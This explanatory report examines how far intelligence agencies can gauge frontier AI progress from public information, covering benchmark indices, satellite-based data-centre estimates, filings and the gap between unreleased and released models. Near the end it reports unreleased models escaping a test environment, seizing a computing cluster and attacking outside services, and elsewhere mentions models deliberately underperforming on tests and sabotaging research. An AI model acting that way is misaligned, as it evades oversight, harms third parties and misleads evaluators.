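# Can National Security Agencies Track AI Progress from Public Information, and What Does That Mean for Secrecy?

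## What does the claim say, and what counts as special access?

"Frontier AI" commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the companies that build them. These companies publish a lot, such as the test scores of the models they sell, but they also withhold a lot, including unreleased models and training methods. How much they should disclose is a long-running dispute in AI policy. One recurring argument is that intelligence agencies will find out how far AI has advanced whether or not anyone publishes it, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from everyone other than foreign governments.

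That argument rests on an assumption about what agencies know. The assumption mostly concerns progress data, meaning information about how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve (test scores, computing power, and measured gains in the speed of research). Whether the assumption is right depends on the agency, the information, and how the agency gets it.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

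The claim has a weak version, that agencies can read public information, and a strong version, that they will learn what matters even if nobody publishes it.

The weak claim is close to true by definition, since intelligence officers can read a company's website like anyone else. It doesn't establish that they do read it, or that they understand it. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, from a research centre on AI governance, describes decision-makers who often lack essential information even about today's AI systems. The strong claim is a prediction about how well spying and legal powers work, and needs its own evidence.

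The two claims have opposite implications for disclosure, though they are easy to confuse because both describe agencies as well informed. If agencies know only what is public, every publication informs foreign agencies, and withholding information keeps them ignorant. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, applies this reasoning to declassified documents. It argues that China and Russia are probably training language models to learn from US disclosures, so the US may have to declassify more cautiously. If the strong claim holds, withholding information keeps it from the public but not from foreign agencies.

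Daniel Kokotajlo states the strong claim plainly in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which argues for disclosure. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that "the CCP will find out what's happening anyway", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb, which hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He narrows the claim considerably in a footnote, where he writes that rivals will know what is happening "even if they don't have the weights and code".

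The Manhattan Project alone is not enough to support the strong claim, because its history also includes a case against it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts that several of the project's scientists later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had largely driven the haste of their work. So although the Soviet Union learned the American secret, the United States misjudged how far its rivals had got, despite having every reason to find out.

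*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the clearest example of how people slide from the weak claim to the strong one. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that their abilities grow extremely fast. The post collects common objections to the idea that a company could keep one secret. One is that foreign agencies, particularly China's, would likely discover it anyway. Another is that the computing and energy needs would be hard to hide, which the post illustrates with a satellite picture of a giant data centre under construction. The picture supports the weak claim, since anyone can look at the building. But the post replies that data centres serving weak models to consumers look very similar to those running powerful AI agents for the company itself. Anyone who concludes from seeing the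 building that we would know what happens inside it has moved to the strong claim without adding any evidence.

Researchers who design international limits on AI tend to be more careful here, because their schemes fail if violators can hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information) might work against violators who do not conceal themselves. For covert projects, it proposes using human sources and intercepted communications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more pessimistic and warns that states may struggle to detect a clandestine effort even with every intelligence tool they have.

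*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a form of deterrence in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the ability to halt frontier AI. This deterrence is stable only if each country can see well into the others' projects. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and they list how high it will be after that as a research question. All of these works rely on the judgment of people planning for an opponent who hides, and none checks the strong claim against a record of detections and misses.

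### Five kinds of information

An agency may want any of five things, and the strong claim could be true of one and false of another.

- Results of released models: the scores, prices and observable behaviour of products that customers can use.
- Results of unreleased models: the same facts about models that a company still keeps for itself, including how much they help its own staff.
- Training methods, often called algorithmic secrets: the ideas and recipes that make a model better for the same computing power.
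- Model weights: the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model.
- A company's plans: what it means to build, when, and with whose money.

Methods and weights are both secrets, but they leak in different ways. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as part of a proposal for a US–China agreement, calls algorithmic progress "often memorizable". It expects that researchers who go in and out of a secure site would carry most of the algorithms out in their heads. Weights are too large to memorize, so the plan tries to keep them in by capping outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leave. Results are the easiest to leak, because one person can repeat a sentence like "The new model doubles our speed."

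The plan also shows how the AI Futures Project limits the strong claim. The group expects Beijing to know what is happening in American laboratories, but not how to do the same thing. Its plan recommends making nearly all AI research public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic response, summarizes this as letting everyone see roughly anything that an AI researcher can see, such as training code or architecture designs. The group accepts, as the main drawback, that algorithms would probably leak to covert projects. Publication could not have that drawback if rivals already had the algorithms.

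### The routes, and where special access begins

- Reading means going through whatever is in print or online, from research papers to job advertisements.
- Buying data means paying for commercial records and databases.
- Satellite imagery shows a site from above, and so reveals buildings and their growth.
- Testing products means using a released model and measuring what it can do.
- Voluntary or compelled access means that a company shows an agency unpublished material, by agreement or because the law requires it.
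- Informants are people with inside knowledge who pass it on, whether as spies, whistleblowers or careless talkers.
- Hacking means entering a company's computer systems without permission.

Anyone with enough money can read published material, buy data, order satellite pictures and test products. From here on, "special access" means any access the general public lacks. This includes the other three routes: access by agreement or law, informants, and hacking.

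Official US definitions draw this line differently. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, classes commercial databases as open-source intelligence, along with newspapers and the internet. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information* uses a broader definition, which includes data that a company voluntarily gives the government for its exclusive use and excludes only what the government obtains by compulsion, such as through a court order. A dataset that an AI company gave to only one agency would therefore count as "commercially available", even though no member of the public could buy it. This report is concerned with who can know what, so it treats such a dataset as special access. Other governments can also make ordinary purchases of data. ODNI's *Intelligence Community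 Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) lists "foreign adversaries" among the buyers of personal data.

"Special access" here is broader than the classification term "special access program", which means a classified program with security measures beyond those for ordinary classified information (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). Under Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, only a few senior officials may create such a program unless the president authorises otherwise. They may do so when a statute requires it, or when they find both that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect it. These programs exclude most people who hold a security clearance. In the wider sense, an outside tester who tries an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement has special access without needing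 a clearance.

The comparison below shows roughly which kinds of information each route can reach. For informants and hacking, "yes" means that the route can reach the information, though an attempt may still fail.

| Route | Released models' results | Unreleased models' results | Training methods | Model weights | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes | Only if disclosed | Published part | Only if released openly | Announced part |
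| Buying data | Partly | No | No | No | Hints |
| Satellite imagery | No | No | No | No | Hints |
| Testing products | Yes | No | Hints | No | No |
| Voluntary or compelled access | Yes | If the terms cover it | If the terms cover it | If the terms cover it | If the terms cover it |
| Informants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The distinction between released and unreleased models is the best supported part of the table. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it may be relatively easy to infer a released system's approximate ability by using it or watching its economic effects. They consider a model that a company uses only internally harder to monitor, and they name cyber espionage and human sources as tools for doing so. Barnett and Scher point out that even with a released model,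 the developer can deliberately make it underperform on tests, and that nobody has a general method for showing the most a model could do.

Analysts can sometimes learn a little more from public information than anyone meant to publish. Barnett and Scher suggest tracking whether experts have dropped out of public view or stopped publishing, since their silence may point to a secret project. That silence would not show what the project had achieved.

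### Four parties who may or may not know

A home agency is an intelligence agency of the country where an AI company is based, and a foreign agency is an intelligence agency of any other country. The same agency can be both, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) is a home agency for OpenAI and a foreign one for a laboratory in Beijing. The strong claim covers five kinds of information and two kinds of agency, so it is ten separate claims, and a good argument for one may not support another.

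Home agencies can ask developers for access to their models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, requires officials including the director of the NSA to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Under the order, the government also asks developers to share certain new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). In August leading companies agreed to a framework for these reviews, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration does not plan to publish it.

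Different parts of a government can also know different things about a project. Kokotajlo's remark about Congress and the Soviet Union shows that a foreign leader can know more about a project than the legislature that pays for it.

The argument tends to leave out rival companies. They care most about training methods, and they have neither a home agency's legal powers nor, normally, a foreign agency's spies. Evidence that the Chinese government would know something anyway therefore doesn't show whether a domestic competitor would.

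### An example: a model that doubles research speed

Suppose a company has an unreleased model that lets its researchers work twice as fast. This is plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI agents did significant engineering work at AI companies.

If the company releases a model every four months, the public has so far seen four months of progress in each release. From now on each release would contain eight months of progress at the old pace if research speed alone limited progress. In practice computing power limits it too, so the jump would be smaller. After four months, outsiders see one unusually large improvement, which a bigger training run or a single good idea could equally explain. After eight months they see another and may begin to suspect a pattern. By then the company has done sixteen months of work at the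 old pace. Any time the company holds a finished model before release adds to the delay, and Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that this gap was usually three to nine months.

An employee could speak up sooner. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* discusses almost exactly this case and suggests that people might dismiss a claim that "our AI is capable of massively speeding up research" as more hype. Fewer employees might know if a small team directs thousands of AI workers and the company keeps its other teams apart. Investors could also leak the secret, because a company that needs money has to tell them something. The post's central guess for the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion, and it suggests that a company could earn revenue from weaker models while keeping its best one private.

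A rival company sees the same information as the public, but it also knows how much its own models help its own staff. It can use that knowledge to make an educated guess about a competitor of similar strength.

The home agency is better placed, but not by as much as it might seem. The 30 days in the June order are counted back from the date other partners get the model, and a model that the company reserves for its own researchers has no such date. The classified tests measure cyber capabilities, not research speed. Even with access to the model, officials might not learn of the doubling unless they asked the company and it answered.

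A foreign agency can't learn about an unreleased model by testing the company's products. It needs an informant or a successful hack. Kokotajlo may well be right that either could easily pass on the fact that a rival's researchers work twice as fast, but the agency would still have neither the model nor the methods that produced it.

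## What can an agency learn about AI progress from public sources?

An agency without special access can measure fairly well what released models can do and how much computing power a company has. Testers supply the evidence on models. The evidence on computing power comes from satellite pictures, permits, financial filings and chip sales. All of these measures have errors, some large enough to change an agency's conclusions.

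### Scores of released models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so analysts merge many benchmarks into an index. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which treats models like students who sat different but overlapping exams. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability at the same time, so Epoch can place two models on one scale even if nobody gave them the same tests.

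An index score means little by itself, so analysts usually convert a gap in scores into a gap in time. Barry did this in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of the index that covers only hacking skills. The highest-scoring open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

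METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which fail more often as the tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In August 2025, METR's central estimate for GPT-5 was a little over two hours, with a wide 95% interval of about one hour to about four and a half. Newer models have much longer horizons, which are harder to measure because few people have written and timed tasks that take days.

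How far behind a model looks also depends on the choice of index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the level of a closed US model within 93 days and that the Progress Index places it among the strongest open-weight models. It also reports that the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. These findings can both be true because matching an earlier model is easier than matching the current leader.

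Developers also publish their own test results, in documents called system cards or technical reports. These can include tests that outsiders couldn't run, such as those on a model with its safeguards switched off. But the developer chooses which tests to report, and a 2026 US government test gives an idea of how much that choice can matter.

### A government test of a foreign model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI, 2026). CAISI ran the model on rented servers, so it didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation.

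CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the list in advance so that it could not pick tests on which the model happened to do badly. Two of the nine were private, including PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. Private tests matter because a developer may have trained its model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. To check that it was running the model properly, CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public set of graduate-level science questions.

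It then combined the scores with a simple formula. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results and rescaled them so that 400 points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, also give or take 28. On a task of any given difficulty, GPT-5.5 therefore had about 14 times better odds.

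The gap varied widely between tests. DeepSeek's model got 90% on the public science questions and GPT-5.5 got 96%. Their scores were 44% and 78% on PortBench, and 32% and 71% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

Overall, CAISI found the model as capable as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model matched US models that were about two months old. An analyst who read only DeepSeek's report would have underestimated the gap by about six months.

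CAISI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the test questions or serve testers a different model. GLM-5.2 matched a US model from December 2025 overall, a gap of about six months, and one from February 2026 in hacking, a gap of about four months. Without a custom prompt from Z.ai, scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower.

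Governments can test a newly released model quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and posted the weights later that month (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint test of the model's hacking skills on July 23, a week after the release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

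Other testers find smaller gaps than the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek. The UK institute had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, according to The Decoder. Mozilla reported four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. EconoTimes reported 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the public estimates range from about three to eight months. Part of the spread reflects real differences, since the testers looked at different models at different times, and the rest comes from the choice of tests. An agency could safely conclude that the best downloadable Chinese models trail by months, not years, but it couldn't tell from a single estimate whether the gap had shrunk by a month.

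Testers also find mainly what they look for. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A model could do well on every benchmark and still behave badly in a situation that none of them covers. The committee's report has a classified annex, so it evidently drew on more than public testing.

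### Filings, chip sales and job advertisements

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose facts about their business that private companies can keep secret. SpaceX, whose xAI division builds AI models, filed for a stock market listing in 2026. The filing showed that Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026). The filing also gave chip counts and power figures for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

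Companies still have some choice over what they disclose in filings. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes an earlier draft that gave a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2. SpaceX removed the figure before filing. Epoch AI normally assumes a construction cost of $12 million per megawatt. If the two figures cover the same items, an analyst who applied Epoch AI's assumption to this site would overstate its construction cost more than fourfold.

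Suppliers' disclosures can reveal an unlisted company's plans. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out gas turbines, had orders for 1,700 megawatts in 2025. SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip industry research firm, worked out that 67% of those orders, about 1,140 megawatts, were for xAI. This was a strong hint about xAI's plans well before SpaceX's filing. Chinese companies also disclose financial information when they list their shares. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 could give Z.ai's 2025 revenue, $105 million.

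Chip sales limit how much computing power a country can have, but outsiders usually have to estimate them. For Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025. Epoch estimates a total of about 1.5 million by the end of March 2026, with 907,000 of one Ascend model and 600,000 of another. SemiAnalysis's figures also add up to about 1.5 million by then, assuming shipments in early 2026 continued at the rate it expected for 2025. This agreement is some evidence that the estimates are accurate, but it would be weaker evidence if both groups relied on the same supply-chain sources.

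Official figures can settle narrower questions. Nvidia made its H20 chip for the Chinese market, but reported in 2025 that it had sold none in China during one quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Such figures omit smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a public estimate of China's total computing power. Its authors hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate, but they don't know whether it does.

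Job advertisements are the weakest evidence of this kind. An advertisement for engineers who know a particular chip, or for electricians in a new town, hints at what a company plans to do. But companies advertise jobs they never fill, and an advertisement can't show whether the work succeeded.

### From satellite pictures to computing power

A satellite picture doesn't show chips, but it does show the equipment that cools them. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment reveals roughly how much power the chips can draw. The method here comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Analysts first identify a data center by its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. They count the cooling units and the fans on them, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then they calculate:

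IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads for servers and other equipment)

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers, excluding what the site uses for cooling and lighting. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance.

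The method can be very accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit for the site indicated. But Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch estimates that a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

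Until late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's IT power at 946 megawatts. Anyone can turn that into a rough chip count:

1. SpaceX's filing describes one group of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips that uses about 210 megawatts, and another of 110,000 GB300 chips that uses 220. That is 1.9 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings it to about 2.2 to 2.3 kilowatts.
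2. Dividing 946 megawatts by that gives 415,000 to 435,000 chips.
3. If the power figure could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the range widens to between 300,000 and 610,000 chips.
4. Each of these chips performs like about 2.5 H100s, so the site has between 740,000 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch's own figure was 1,112,000. It was more precise because the filing gave chip numbers directly. These included at least 220,000 more GB300s in the next phase of expansion, for a total of about 440,000.

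On November 27, Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site to 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*). The new figures fall near the top of the range above. They also changed the ranking. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had placed a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second. Public estimates give a good idea of how big such a site is but are much less reliable for ranking sites of similar size.

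Estimates also go out of date quickly. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. An agency that relies on six-month-old pictures could miss almost half of a fast-growing site's current computing power.

### The Horinger comparison

The same method works on sites that a foreign government would not let analysts visit. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest data centers, Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its roofs had few cooling towers, which made it unlikely to house powerful AI chips.

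That left four completed buildings, three of which appeared to be running. The evidence was quite indirect. One picture showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite takes the picture. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were inside from those Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened.

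| | Colossus 2 (before the November 27 revision) | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| IT power in use | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Chips | About 440,000 from Nvidia | About 113,000 from Huawei |
| Performance per chip, in H100s | About 2.5 | About 0.76 for the main type |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000) |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 1,180 | About 480 |

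Horinger therefore had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The uncertainty about Horinger alone means the share could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Epoch later revised its figure for Colossus 2, which lowers the central estimate to 5.5%. The American site is far larger under all of these estimates.

Horinger uses 18% as much power as Colossus 2 did, but its Huawei chips do less computing for each unit of electricity. An agency that compared only the buildings and their cooling would therefore have overestimated Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. The type of chip is also the hardest thing for outside analysts to determine. On November 6, Epoch revised its assessment of the chips at another Huawei site, in Wuhu, and cut its estimate of the site's capacity from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 megawatts to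 197.

The comparison covers only two sites, so the gap between countries may differ from the one it shows. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Many small data centers could add up to a lot of computing power without attracting attention.

### Capacity and use

An estimate of a site's computing power shows what a company could do with it. Suppose Colossus 2 ran at 40% of its theoretical peak for 100 days, a plausible training run for a model. At Epoch's earlier figure of 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, it would perform about 8 × 10²⁷ operations. The same run at Horinger would reach about 6 × 10²⁶. These are useful ceilings on the training run each site could manage alone in that time, though either site could spend the 100 days serving customers instead.

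Satellite images reveal little about how a data center is used. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing power at Colossus 1, the older data center of its competitor SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Yet when Epoch AI examined a satellite image from June 15, it found no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building.

An agency normally has to learn a site's intended use from people. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek plans to use the chips to run models for customers and has no current plans to train models on them. This information came from people familiar with the matter, and satellite images could not have shown how DeepSeek intends to use the chips.

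### Why several sources are better than one

Combining sources helps an agency estimate a site's computing power because each source supplies a different part of the calculation. At Horinger, the pictures showed that four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Reports on the wider area put the share of server racks in use at about 76%, which lowers the estimate to about 217 megawatts. Sales figures suggested which chips were in the racks, and Huawei's own disclosures gave their speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also uses a local government notice showing that the fourth building had passed an official completion step around September 23. Without the sales figures, an analyst would know the site's electrical power but not its computing power. The pictures were needed too, because sales figures show how many chips China had but not where they were.

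Combining several estimates of the same quantity also reduces the error. If four independent estimates are each usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, their average is usually within a factor of about 1.2. Epoch had six sources on power use at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. Combining estimates helps less when the sources share a mistake, for example because several repeat the same company statement.

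Sources can also correct each other. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, found a March 2026 permit for 41 permanent generators at the power plant for Colossus 2, with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. In mid-May none of them seemed to be in place. Satellite pictures instead showed about 59 other turbines, many on trailers, that could supply about 1.3 gigawatts at the time. The permit was a guide to the site's future power supply.

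An agency could have learned from satellite imagery that the Colossus 2 data center had less capacity than its owner claimed. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that it had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch's researchers found only about 350 megawatts of cooling in a satellite picture, as Tom's Hardware reported. SpaceX's filing later that year supports the researchers. In it, the company described two groups of chips totaling about 430 megawatts and listed the next 400 megawatts as a future expansion.

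The other check is a forecast Epoch AI made in November 2025. It predicted that Colossus 2 would reach one gigawatt in February 2026 and would be the most powerful AI data center of that year, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch later estimated that the site had 490 megawatts of IT power in April and 946 in June, so it was about four months late. The predicted size was much closer. The revised estimate of November 2026 is about 5% above the forecast, and Epoch lists Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data center by IT power. This comparison relies largely on Epoch's own estimates, although the filing independently supports the figures up to April. An agency using the forecast would have known roughly how much computing power to expect more than half a year ahead, but would have expected it too soon.

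## What do public sources leave out?

Product tests and satellite images reveal little about a company's best model until the company releases it. The internal gap is the difference, in time or ability, between that model and the company's best public one. Estimates of the gap range from a few weeks to ten months, partly because people use different events to mark its start and end.

### Estimates of the internal gap

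Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project in April 2025, guessed that three to nine months pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the company announces it. He offered no data for this guess. He expected the gap to grow because the leaders of an AGI project would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown.

Dates are known for a few models. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which Buck wrote for the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives them for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. For a third model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is dated April 7, and *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, gives the day staff got an early version.

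| Model | Inside the company | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished the main stage of training | Release | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early version existed by November 2023 | Release in September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026 | Test results on April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Existed by August 2026 | No release planned | Open-ended |

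These gaps measure different things. For part of GPT-4's seven-month gap, the product was still unfinished. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that companies spend months testing and refining a model before release. Mythos Preview's six-week gap ended when Anthropic published test scores, although the model was not yet generally available. Outsiders could read the scores but couldn't check them.

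Buck's own estimate is lower. Buck thinks working inside a frontier company is about as useful as knowing what outsiders will know 2.5 months from now, and the company staff Buck asked gave similar answers. But Buck is an outsider who talks to company researchers all the time and hears the rumours, so an analyst who reads only published material would be further behind. Buck expected competition to keep the gap small until AI began to speed up research at one company, which could then hold back its best models.

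Model 2 may be an early sign of that. Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026 in one of the risk reports it issues every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). The report called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026) and a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it but isn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a company never releases a model, the gap closes only when some public model catches up. If it finishes the model just after a risk report, readers may not hear of it for six months.

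### What unreleased models have already done

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios in November 2026 and described unreleased models "far more powerful than what they've already released publicly". Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. In these replies, neither spokesperson disputed the claim about the models' power.

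The sources gave no test scores, dates or model names, so it's hard to reconcile their description with Anthropic's in August. Either the models had improved a lot in three months, or employees used different standards from those in the risk report.

Mills also lists results that anyone can examine. One of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with a research version of Claude that the public can't use. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These proofs are much better evidence than an anonymous description, because mathematicians can check them without access to the models. A proof shows the minimum a model can do in mathematics, but not how long the model had existed, how much computing power it used, or whether it is equally good at designing experiments. The company also chooses when to release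 a proof, so an agency can't assume that the model gained the ability on that date.

Public sources can leave out accidents that AI companies aren't required to disclose. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. IFP, a US think tank, described the incident in a 2026 policy report and pointed out that neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose it.

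### Why research automation is the hardest thing to see

AI research automation means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. It matters more than any single test score because it affects how quickly all the scores will rise, but it leaves few traces outside the company doing it. Staff give tasks to AI agents, which run on the same kind of servers the company uses for its customers. The public sees the results only in the next model, where they are mixed with the effects of more computing power and better data.

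In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of automation and its effects on progress and human oversight. They recommend that outside groups start with two, researcher headcount and the use of computing power, because public sources contain some usable information on both. What public sources leave out about the other 12 depends mostly on who holds the data.

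| Measure | Could an outsider estimate it? |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Yes, for released models |
| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | Yes, for released models, but at high cost |
| Tests of whether a company's oversight catches sabotage by an AI | No |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating | Yes, for released models |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Partly, if the amount used in training is known |
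| Staff views on how much AI speeds them up | Only what the company or its staff disclose |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | No |
| Researchers' use of time | No |
| Defects in AI-generated research work | No |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Only incidents that become public |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Number roughly; performance no |
| Use of computing power by activity | Roughly, from spending |
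| Capital share of research spending | Roughly, if accounts separate computing from pay |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Only if the company publishes them |

Researchers' use of time is perhaps the most direct measure of automation, but outsiders can't see it. Software could record how many hours researchers spend writing code or designing experiments themselves, and how many they spend instructing AI agents and reviewing the agents' work. A large shift towards instructing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation.

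The measures that outsiders can estimate are ambiguous. Analysts can count a company's researchers on LinkedIn, and a drop could mean that AI has replaced some of them. But Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might hire more people while it automates quickly. For computing power, the revealing figure is how much a company uses to run models for its own staff compared with customers. Public estimates based on spending don't separate the two, and in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing even how much computing power they used for the main stage of training.

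The capital share has a simple definition:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

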